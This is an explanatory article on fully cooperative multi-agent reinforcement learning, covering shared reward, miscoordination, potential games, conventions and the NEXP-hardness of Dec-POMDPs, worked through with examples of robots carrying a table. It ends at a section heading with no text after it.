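# Fully Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning: What Shared Reward Solves and What It Leaves

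## What it means for agents to share one reward

Fully cooperative multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn a task together by trial and error and all receive the same reward for each outcome. It is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which also covers agents that directly compete and agents whose interests only partly align. Because the agents share one reward, none can gain at another's expense. They may still fail to reach the best outcome available to them, a problem called miscoordination. Each agent also has to work out how much its own actions contributed to the team's reward, which is the problem of credit assignment.

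### Two robots and a table

Boutilier and Brafman (2001), in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, describe two agents that must move a large set of blocks from one room to another. Instead of carrying the blocks one at a time, the agents do better to load them onto a table and lift it from both sides. If only one agent lifts, the blocks fall off. In the other room, the agents may want the blocks to fall, and all of them slide off at once if exactly one agent drops its side. Whether "lift" or "drop" is a good action therefore depends on what the other agent does at the same moment.

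In this literature, an agent is anything that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Here the two agents are robots. The state is the full situation, including the position of the table, the robots and every block. An observation is what one robot's sensors pick up, which may be much less than the state. At each step both robots act, and their two actions together are the joint action. A robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, based either on its latest observation or on everything it has observed and done so far. Each joint action is followed by a reward, a number measuring how good the result was. The return is the total reward over the whole task.

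Boutilier and Brafman assume a central controller that works out the plan and gives each agent its part. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward instead of a plan, and the robots have to learn from it that they should lift together.

### The Markov game

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Zhang, in *A Gentle Introduction to MARL*, a set of lecture slides on multi-agent reinforcement learning, traces the model to work by Shapley in 1953. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into machine learning. A Markov game with *n* agents has these parts:

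- a set of states *S*;
- a set of actions *A*ᵢ for each agent *i*, so that one choice from each agent gives a joint action **a** = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ);
- a transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward function *R*ᵢ(*s*, **a**) for each agent *i*;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

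Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward it receives *t* steps from now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Littman also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action. A Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, the basis of ordinary reinforcement learning, when there is only one agent, and to the payoff table of elementary game theory when there is only one state. When each member of a team observes only part of the state, the standard model is a related one, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

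### Three reward structures

Nothing in the definition so far makes the agents partners or rivals. That depends on how the reward functions relate to one another. In the fully cooperative case they are all the same function:

*R*₁ = *R*₂ = … = *R*ₙ = *R*.

In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) proposed these games as a general model for coordination and named them multiagent Markov decision processes. Others call them team, common-interest or identical-interest games.

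In the fully competitive case with two agents, *R*₁ + *R*₂ = 0, so one agent gains what the other loses. Littman's paper analysed only this case, and he acknowledged that the restriction prevented him from considering cooperation. The mixed-motive case places no constraint on the reward functions, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The table example can illustrate each of these settings. The task is fully cooperative if one owner gives both robots a point for each block that reaches the other room. It is fully competitive if the robots belong to rivals who want the blocks in different rooms, and each arrival gives one robot a point and takes a point from the other. It is mixed-motive if the robots belong to two firms that both want the blocks moved but each pay for their own robot's battery. Both firms then gain from a successful lift, but each would like the other's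 robot to take the heavier side.

The boundaries are not always this clear. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also counts a task as cooperative when each agent has its own reward function, possibly a private one, and the aim is to maximise the average reward over all agents. If every agent learns from that average, they share one reward and the task is fully cooperative. If each learns only from its own reward, the stated aim is common but the incentives are mixed. A match between two teams is both cooperative and competitive, since team-mates share a reward that is the opposite of the other team's.

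The equation *R*₁ = … = *R*ₙ requires only that the robots receive the same reward. They can still have different information and abilities, and *R* can still be a poor measure of what the owner wants. If the owner rewards delivered blocks and forgets about the doorframe, neither robot has any reason to avoid damaging it.

### Equilibrium and optimum

A simplified version of the table problem covers a single moment, in which each robot either lifts or waits. The owner might set the reward at 10 if both lift, 0 if both wait, and −10 if one lifts alone and the blocks fall. Each cell below needs only one number because both robots receive the same reward.

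| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 10 | −10 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | −10 | 0 |

A team optimum is a joint strategy that achieves the highest possible shared return. In this example, the team optimum is for both robots to lift. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) defines it as a joint strategy in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the rest, meaning that the agent cannot improve on it while the others keep to theirs.

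Both robots lifting is an equilibrium, since a robot that switched to waiting would reduce the shared reward from 10 to −10. In a fully cooperative game, a team optimum is always an equilibrium. But both robots waiting is also an equilibrium. A robot that lifted alone would reduce the reward from 0 to −10, so neither has reason to switch by itself, although both would do better if they switched together. The robots can therefore miscoordinate even though they have no conflict of interest. Much of the research on shared reward studies how learning agents end up in such equilibria and how they might escape them.

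### Learning values from reward

The robots do not start with the payoff table. They have to estimate it from experience, and one of the simplest and most widely used ways to do so is Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, its current estimate of the return that follows if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. When it takes *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it revises the estimate:

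*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ].

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. If a robot values lifting at 2, lifts, receives 10 and the task ends there, then with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 2.8. The robot usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it must sometimes try others, which is called exploration. Q-learning reaches the correct values for a single agent that can see the state of a world with fixed rules, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α slowly enough.

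Claus and Boutilier distinguish two ways to apply this method to a team. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Robot 1 would keep one value for lifting and one for waiting. A joint-action learner observes what the others do and estimates the value of each joint action, so Robot 1 would keep four values, one for each cell of the table. To choose an action, it must also guess what its partner will do. In Claus and Boutilier's version, it bases this guess on how often the partner has taken each action in the past, and weights the joint-action values by those frequencies.

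A partner that is also learning causes trouble because the best action can change as the partner's behavior changes. Suppose Robot 2 lifts one time in four. Lifting is then worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5 to Robot 1, and waiting is worth ¼ × (−10) + ¾ × 0 = −2.5, so Robot 1 should wait. If Robot 2 comes to lift half the time, lifting is worth 0 and waiting −5, so Robot 1 should lift, even though the table of rewards is the same. To an independent learner, the environment itself appears to change, and researchers call such an environment nonstationary. A joint-action learner can keep its four values and revise only its estimate of how often Robot 2 lifts, but it must be able to observe Robot 2's actions.

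Nonstationarity removes the convergence guarantee that Q-learning has with one agent. Littman wrote in 1994 that training two Q-learners at once had no mathematical justification and was prone to "locking up", with both agents ceasing to learn too early. Yet it did surprisingly well in some of his tests on a simple soccer game. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that independent Q-learning can perform well, but that when it converges, and to what, is still an open question.

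### Ways to train a team

Since the robots share one reward, an obvious remedy is to treat them as a single agent. A central controller receives both robots' observations and picks their joint action, so any single-agent method can be used. Amato calls this centralised training and execution. This approach needs fast, reliable communication while the robots work, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. With ten actions per robot, two robots have 100 joint actions and five have 100,000. It can still succeed on a large scale. Amato gives the example of AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in which one central agent controls all the units on its side.

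At the other extreme, each robot learns independently from its own observations and the common reward. Amato calls this decentralised training and execution. It scales easily, and it is the only choice when agents must learn while deployed, without training together first. It also gives them the least information to learn from. As Du and colleagues point out, when one agent acts usefully and another unhelpfully, the agents cannot tell from a single shared reward whose action earned it.

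The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies in between. The learning algorithm uses information from all the agents, but each agent's resulting policy needs only what that agent can observe. For example, engineers might train the two robots in a simulator that records both cameras and the exact tilt of the table. Each robot then acts using only its own camera in the real building. This approach requires a separate training phase in which the extra information is available, which a simulator or laboratory can often provide.

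### Where shared rewards arise

Fully cooperative tasks arise mostly where one owner assigns several machines to one job. Even then, the designer chooses whether the machines share a reward. A warehouse company with a hundred mobile robots can reward each robot for the orders it completes, or reward all of them whenever any robot completes an order. The task is fully cooperative only with the shared reward. Individual rewards may lead the robots to compete for the easy orders. Cars on a public road are further from full cooperation because their passengers all want to avoid a collision, but each wants to arrive early.

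Software agents fit the pattern more loosely. A company may have several language-model agents (language models that act over many steps with tools and messages) work on one program. The company is then the single principal, the person or organisation the agents act for, and it wants one result. But agents can all read the same instruction without having learned from a common reward. For them, *R*₁ = … = *R*ₙ may describe what the company hopes for but little of how training shaped their behaviour.

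### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof about shared reward applies only to cases that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of them. Some proofs concern the game itself and hold however the agents learn, while others concern a single learning algorithm. Amato reports, for example, that distributed Q-learning, a variant that ignores worse-than-expected results, converges to optimal policies if every agent sees the full state and the task involves no chance. Independent Q-learning has no such guarantee under those conditions and can get stuck short of the optimum. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case, as Amato notes of the Dec-POMDP, so a particular team's problem may be easier than the theorem suggests. Experiments in small games cover far fewer cases, but researchers can find the team optimum in the payoff table, check whether the learners reached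 it and, if they did not, usually see why. Researchers need further evidence to show that the same cause is at work in a practical setting such as a warehouse.

In larger simulated tasks, the best possible score is often unknown, so tests rank learning algorithms against one another without showing how far the top one falls short of that score. Many of these tests also use self-play, in which agents work with the partners they trained with. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately, so it can reveal habits that work only with a familiar partner.

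Studies of language-model teams examine systems close to those that companies now deploy. But these teams' failures are harder to interpret, because an ambiguous instruction or a weak model can ruin a joint task as easily as poor coordination can. Comparison with experiments that give agents different goals helps show which difficulties a shared reward removes and which it only hides. Incidents with deployed agents show that a given harm can happen outside the laboratory, but they rarely isolate the cause. Estimating how often the harm occurs also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

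## Formal results: what identical rewards remove

*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* describes the multiagent Markov decision process, a model in which all agents share one utility function. This removes two problems that may arise when agents have conflicting interests: bargaining over how to divide a gain, and coalitions that profit at the expense of everyone outside. Every agent receives the full reward, so there is nothing to divide. A coalition has no reason to break away because anything that raises its members' reward raises everyone else's equally.

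When agents have identical rewards, one can plan for the team as if it were a single decision maker, and standard planning methods yield an optimal joint policy, which assigns a joint action to each state. But the agents still choose their actions separately, and choices that are each sensible can be bad in combination.

Suppose the two robots are carrying their table down a corridor with a pillar in the middle. They earn 10 if both pass on the same side, and −10 if they pass on different sides and the table hits the pillar.

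| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 10 | −10 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | −10 | 10 |

A central controller could pick either side for both robots. Without one, both robots can know this table perfectly and still hit the pillar, because one may follow the optimal plan that goes left while the other follows the one that goes right. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, their expected reward is 0.

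### Every team optimum is an equilibrium

The link between the best outcome and individual incentives has a two-line proof. Let **o** be a team optimum, and let (*s*ᵢ, **o**₋ᵢ) be the same joint strategy with agent *i* switched to another strategy *s*ᵢ.

1. Because **o** is a team optimum, *R*(**o**) ≥ *R*(**s**) for every joint strategy **s**, including (*s*ᵢ, **o**₋ᵢ).
2. *R* is also agent *i*'s own payoff, so agent *i* cannot gain by switching to *s*ᵢ alone. This holds for every agent, so **o** is a Nash equilibrium.

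*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this "obvious point" to the economists Marschak and Radner, who published it in 1972. The proof does not depend on what the agents can see, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the same result for the Dec-POMDP, where each agent has only private observations.

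The converse is false, and the same paper proves this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, *K* if both choose 1, and −*P* if they differ, where *K* and *P* are positive. Setting *K* and *P* to 10 gives the lifting game from the previous section, in which both robots waiting is an equilibrium. Raising *K* to a million does not change that, because an agent that switches alone still lowers the team's reward from 0 to −*P*. The gap between an equilibrium and the team optimum can therefore be arbitrarily large.

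Economists have long asked whether the worse equilibrium is in some sense less reasonable. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, considers a game where two agents each earn 3 at one equilibrium, 1 at the other and 0 if they fail to match. He notes that Kohlberg and Mertens, who developed a well-known theory of stable equilibria, said nothing about the difference between the two. His own criterion adds up the gains and losses along the path from one equilibrium to the other. The first agent to leave the worse equilibrium loses 1 and the agent that follows gains 3, so the total incentive to move is +2. In the opposite direction it is −2. The criterion therefore selects the better equilibrium, but the agent that moves first still faces a loss unless it expects its partner to follow.

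### Improving one agent at a time

Games with identical rewards belong to a larger class that Monderer and Shapley described in 1996, the potential games. A game has an exact potential if there is a single function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent changes its action, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in Φ:

*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) = Φ(*a*ᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ) − Φ(*a*ᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ).

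With identical rewards every *u*ᵢ is *R*, so *R* itself serves as Φ.

Suppose the number of joint actions is finite and the agents take turns, each changing its action only if the change strictly improves its payoff. Every change raises Φ, so the team never returns to an earlier joint action and must eventually stop. It stops where no agent can improve its payoff alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

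The equilibrium reached may be a poor one, though. In the lifting game, the order of moves alone can decide whether the team reaches the best outcome or stays at the second best. Suppose Robot 1 is lifting and Robot 2 is waiting, for a reward of −10. If Robot 2 moves next, it lifts and the team's reward rises to 10. If Robot 1 moves next, it stops lifting, the reward rises only to 0, and neither robot has reason to change again.

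Agents that choose from a continuous range can get stuck in the same way. In an example from *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026), two agents each choose a number, and the potential reaches its maximum of 5 at (0, 0). If agent 1 starts at 4 and the agents take turns choosing their best responses, they get stuck at (4, −4). The paper proves that this cannot happen in its class of games when the collective-benefit part of the payoff is differentiable. Roughly, on a smooth hill with a single peak, a point where no step along either axis leads uphill must be the top. On a sharp diagonal ridge, a step by either agent alone can lead downhill even though a joint step along the ridge leads up. The result does not apply to the lifting game, where each robot's choice is all or nothing.

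Having a potential is also a much weaker condition than having a common reward. Yildiz (2024) points out in his lecture slides *Potential Games* that agents in games with a potential respond to unilateral changes as though they had a common payoff, even when their interests conflict considerably, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Replacing each payoff with the sum

Giving each agent the sum of both payoffs in a game with conflict shows what a shared reward removes. Each cell in the table below lists agent 1's payoff, agent 2's payoff and, after the arrow, the sum that both would receive instead.

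| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 → 6 | 0, 5 → 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 → 5 | 1, 1 → 2 |

With the original payoffs, each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each. The game has a potential function, which equals 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Starting from mutual cooperation, if the agents switch one at a time to the action that pays them more, the potential rises from 0 to 3 while the total payoff falls from 6 to 2.

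With the sum as the reward, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects. The agents do not need to predict each other or agree on anything, so the problem disappears.

The result is different for the battle of the sexes. In the standard version, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

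| Battle of the sexes | Agent 2 picks football | Agent 2 picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks football** | 2, 1 → 3 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks ballet** | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 2 → 3 |

When the payoffs are summed, each agent values both evenings at 3, so they no longer disagree about where to go. But summing doesn't help them choose the same evening. This leaves a pure coordination problem, like the corridor with the pillar.

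The sum also depends on the units. If agent 2's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were ten times as large, its incentives would not change, but the four sums would become 33, 50, 5 and 11. The team's best outcome would then be for agent 1 to cooperate while agent 2 defects. A single owner can choose the units when setting the reward, but separate owners would have to agree on them, which brings back the bargaining that a common reward was meant to avoid.

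### Sharing only part of the reward

A designer can also give each agent its own payoff plus α times the total. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, look for the smallest α at which some equilibrium reaches the highest total. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the pair's total by 1, so α must be at least 2. The battle of the sexes, with the payoffs used here, needs no addition because both of its equilibria already have the highest total. Apt and Schäfer's measure depends only on whether such an equilibrium exists, so it does not reflect the risk that the couple end up in different places.

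Setting α too small can create a coordination problem where there was none. In the prisoner's dilemma with α = 1, if its partner cooperates, an agent earns 10 by defecting and 9 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it earns 3 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. Each agent now wants to do the opposite of the other, so they have to settle which of them will cooperate.

Even when players fully share rewards, only the best equilibrium is certain to improve. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who minimise a weighted average of their own cost and the total cost. One of their examples shows how concern for the total can keep a group in a costly equilibrium. Suppose ten players can use a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 100, and the users of a facility split its cost. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays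 10, and a selfish player would leave to pay 1 alone. A player that cares only about the total would stay, because leaving would open the cheaper facility while the other nine kept the expensive one running, raising the total from 100 to 101.

The same pattern appears in congestion games with linear delays, which model roads or machines that slow down steadily as more players use them. With selfish players, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the optimum. That ratio rises to 3 when every player cares only about the total delay, while the bound on the best equilibrium falls from 2 times the optimum to 1, as follows from the proof about team optima. Chen and colleagues also discuss a case without this drawback. When every player picks one machine from the same set and players do not randomise, the bound on the worst equilibrium falls from 4/3 to 1. Milchtaich gives a more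 general condition, under which making every player care about the total payoff can lower that payoff only if the equilibria involved are not stable in his sense.

### Identical goals and symmetric goals

Two agents can "have the same goal", in the sense that each wants the same thing for itself, without sharing a reward. Suppose two robots both need the only free charging bay, and the one that gets it receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Their goals are symmetric, since swapping the robots' strategies would swap their rewards, but each can gain at the other's expense. The task becomes fully cooperative if the owner gives both robots 1 whenever either of them charges.

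Emmons and colleagues define identical rewards and symmetry separately. Rewards are identical if all agents receive the same payoff for every joint action. A game is symmetric if exchanging the agents' strategies exchanges their expected payoffs in the same way. Their example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis always receive the same payoff, but if Auto has a permit only for the work area and Mobile only for the home area, the game is not symmetric, and the single best plan determines where each taxi goes.

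If both taxis have both permits, the game is also symmetric. The team earns 2 when the taxis take different trips and 1 when they take the same one. There are now two best plans, and nothing in the game distinguishes Auto's role from Mobile's. If the taxis must follow the same rule and cannot tell themselves apart, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5.

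This matters because engineers often train one policy and copy it to every agent. Emmons and colleagues proved that in a symmetric game with identical rewards, a joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if it is locally optimal among symmetric strategies, meaning that no small change made by all the agents alike would improve it. Learning algorithms that improve a policy in small steps can find such strategies even when the payoff table is too large to search. The guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time, so agents may still do better if several change at once in different ways. For example, if Auto goes to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, the expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52, and further specialisation takes it towards 2. The paper shows that, outside certain degenerate games, such improvements are possible exactly when the symmetric optimum involves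 randomising.

Telling the agents apart is not always worthwhile. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Robots that all follow the same random rule would seldom produce exactly one *b*, so they do better to choose *a*.

### Communication, convention and learning

Boutilier described three ways for a team to settle on one of several optimal joint actions. The agents can communicate, follow a convention fixed in advance, or learn to coordinate through repeated experience.

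Communication is the most direct way to coordinate. Robot 1 can announce that it is going left, and Robot 2 can follow. This takes time and a working channel, and the robots still need a prior rule for whose announcement counts if they announce different sides at the same moment.

A convention needs no messages while the agents act. One simple kind is lexicographic, meaning that it works like alphabetical order. The designer ranks the agents and also ranks the actions. Each agent then lists all the optimal joint actions and picks the one that comes first. For the taxis, let Auto rank before Mobile and "home" before "work":

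1. The optimal joint actions are (home, work) and (work, home), with Auto's action written first.
2. Auto ranks first, so its action decides. "Home" comes before "work", which leaves only (home, work).
3. Auto drives home and Mobile drives to work. The team earns 2.

Both taxis carry out the whole calculation and get the same answer, so neither has to guess what the other will do. The ranking of agents is essential because if each taxi took the first action that appeared in any optimal plan, both would drive home and earn 1. Two taxis with identical software therefore need at least an identity number to determine which role each one takes.

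When nobody has supplied a convention, the agents can learn one. At the pillar, the robots might choose sides at random until they match, then keep to those sides. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that they are still uncoordinated after five attempts is 1 in 32. Luck determines which convention they learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a task with two optimal joint policies, "always send 0" and "always send 1". Separate training runs can settle on different policies and both earn perfect scores, although an agent from one run would fail with a partner from the other. Learning is also less reliable when some joint actions are better than others and mistakes are heavily penalized, as in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game.

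### The value of a situation that needs coordination

*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* proposed handling coordination separately in each state. The planner first solves the task as if for a single agent, which gives every state a value. Each state then defines a game in which the payoff of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The agents need to have or learn a convention only in states where this game has more than one optimal joint action.

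The single-agent values in this scheme are calculated as if the team will coordinate successfully later on. If it may not, those values are too high, and the plan can lead the team into avoidable trouble. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) set out to repair this flaw.

Suppose the robots could also take a longer corridor that has no pillar and always earns 5. A planner that treats them as one agent values the pillar corridor at 10 and sends them there. But if the robots have no convention and choose sides at random, the pillar corridor is worth 0 on average, so for a single trip they should take the longer one.

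The answer can change if they make the trip repeatedly, because they can stick to a side once they have matched. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, passing the pillar successfully every time is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and always taking the long corridor is worth 50. Let *V* be the value of choosing the pillar corridor before the robots have matched, and continuing to choose it until they do. Half the time they match at once, and half the time they collide and try again:

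*V* = ½ (10 + 0.9 × 100) + ½ (−10 + 0.9 *V*).

This gives *V* ≈ 82, so the robots should accept some early collisions to establish a convention. With a discount factor below 2/3, the later successes count for too little and the long corridor is better. Boutilier's method adds the state of the coordination mechanism (here, whether the robots have matched yet) to the state of the task, so the agents can decide whether a coordination problem is worth taking on.

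### What the theory assumes

These solutions require the agents to know the common reward and to agree on its values. A lexicographic convention works because every agent derives the same list of optimal joint actions. Suppose instead that each robot has estimated the rewards from its own experience. If Robot 1 estimates 10.1 for passing on the left and 10 for passing on the right, while Robot 2 estimates the reverse, each finds a single best plan and has no tie to break. Both robots then follow the convention correctly but choose different sides and hit the pillar.

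The shared reward *R* must also be each robot's entire payoff. If each robot had its own penalty, such as for the effort of lifting, its payoff would be *R* minus that penalty, and the payoffs would no longer be identical.

Finally, the multiagent Markov decision process assumes that every agent observes the full state. Without this assumption, the proof that a team optimum is an equilibrium still holds, but agents can no longer simply plan centrally and then coordinate state by state. If only Robot 1's camera shows the pillar, Robot 2 does not know that they are in a state where the convention applies.

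## Formal results: how private information keeps teamwork hard

Suppose a barrier blocks one side of the pillar, left or right with equal probability. Robot 1's camera shows which side is open, while Robot 2's camera shows only wall. The robots earn 10 if both take the open side and −10 otherwise. A controller with access to both cameras would earn 10 every time. When the robots act separately, Robot 2 has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the expected reward is 0 even if Robot 1 always takes the open side. The robots agree on the reward and have no tie to break, so a convention like those in the previous section can't make up for the information Robot 2 lacks.

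### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model for such tasks is the Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define as a tuple. In the notation used so far, it is

⟨*I*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *P*, *R*, {Ωᵢ}, *O*, *H*⟩.

*I* is the set of agents. The states *S*, actions *A*ᵢ and transition function *P* are those of a Markov game, and *R* is the one reward function that all agents share. The remaining parts are new:

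- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent *i* can receive;
- *O*(**o** | **a**, *s*′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** = (*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) after joint action **a** has led to state *s*′;
- *H* is the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

At each step, every agent chooses an action using only its own information. The team then receives one reward, and each agent receives its own observation. If every observation reveals the full state, the model reduces to Boutilier's multiagent Markov decision process.

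An agent in a Dec-POMDP generally needs to remember what it has seen. Suppose a lamp at the corridor entrance shows which side is open. Both robots pass the lamp at the first step and reach the pillar at the third, when their cameras show only wall. A policy that uses only the latest picture must choose the same side regardless of what the lamp showed. Amato notes that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

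A single agent can compress its history into a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world, without losing anything useful. A team member may need to keep more of its history. Two histories can leave Robot 1 equally sure which side is open but differ in whether Robot 2 was facing the lamp when the robots passed it. What Robot 2 saw then affects what it will do now, even though it isn't part of the present state. So in general, a team member's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might receive.

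### Counting the policies

The number of such policies grows very quickly. Take an agent with two actions and two possible observations. At horizon 3 it acts once before observing anything, once after one observation and once after two. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories. The policy picks one of two actions for each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. (Some optimal joint policy is always deterministic, so the count can leave out randomised ones.)

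| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With |*A*| actions and |Ω| observations, each agent has |*A*| to the power (|Ω|ᴴ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) policies, and this exponent grows exponentially with the horizon *H*.

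The number of policies does not by itself explain why teams are harder to plan for than single agents. A central controller that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have four joint observations and four joint actions. At horizon 3 it would have 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, policies to choose from, far more than the team's 16,384. But it can work out the best continuation for each joint history separately. The robots cannot do this, because neither sees the other's observations. Each robot's action has to suit all the histories the other might have, so the planner must choose the entries in both policies together.

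### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by the computing resources they need as the input grows. Here the question is whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount of reward. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is like NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

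Bernstein and colleagues proved that the Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete, even with two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

| Who decides | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent (MDP) | The full state | P-complete |
| One agent (POMDP) | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents (Dec-POMDP) | Each a different part | NEXP-complete |

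P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. PSPACE and NEXP are also widely believed to differ, but no one has proved it.

The result also holds for the Dec-MDP, a special case in which the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, as in the barrier problem. The worst-case difficulty therefore comes from dividing the knowledge among the agents.

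The theorem holds even when one planner with a perfect model of the task computes all the policies in advance, so the difficulty does not come from planning separately. The result also applies to centralised training, because each agent still has to act on its own observations.

For an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable under several definitions of the best policy, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The single-agent POMDP is already undecidable in this way, so teamwork is not the cause.

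### The tiling proof

Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are this hard by turning a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete into a task for two agents. The puzzle consists of a board size, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The problem is to decide whether the tiles can fill the board under these rules, with a particular type in the corner. The board size is written in binary, so a short input can specify an enormous board. A 1,024 by 1,024 board has over a million squares, but 20 bits are enough to identify any one of them.

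The task resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms:

1. The process gives each agent the location of one square, bit by bit. Neither agent learns the other's full location.
2. It asks each agent which tile belongs on its square.
3. It makes each agent repeat its location, and secretly checks one bit.
4. It penalises the agents if their tiles conflict. Tiles for the same square must match, tiles for neighbouring squares must obey the rules, and the corner must have the required type.

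The agents can avoid every penalty if and only if they have agreed beforehand on a complete, correct tiling. An agent doesn't know whether its partner has the same square, a neighbouring one or one far away, so its answer has to be right in all these cases. A policy with an expected reward of zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The third step is needed because storing both locations in the state would make the number of states exponentially large, and the puzzle could no longer be translated efficiently into a task. The process stores one bit of each location and uses what the agents repeat to work out how the squares are related. An agent that lies risks a penalty because it cannot tell which of its bits the process will check. For the million-square board, the whole task takes only 44 steps.

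If the agents could compare locations before answering, they would no longer need a tiling. They could answer with any permitted pair of tiles for neighbouring squares, and with almost any tiles for squares far apart.

### Settling for a good policy

Accepting a policy that is only close to the best does not lower the complexity bound in general, as Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*. They modelled teams as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier questions several parties who cannot talk to one another, much as in the tiling proof. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report that even approximating the optimal plan for a Dec-MDP therefore remains in the NEXP range.

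Practical methods give up that guarantee. Some improve one agent's policy at a time, which can leave the team at a poor equilibrium, as in the lifting game.

Restricting agents to memoryless policies makes the search easier. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, proved that finding a good memoryless joint policy is NP-complete, the same as for one agent. The restriction has the drawback shown earlier in the example of the robots at the lamp.

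### How much does conflict add?

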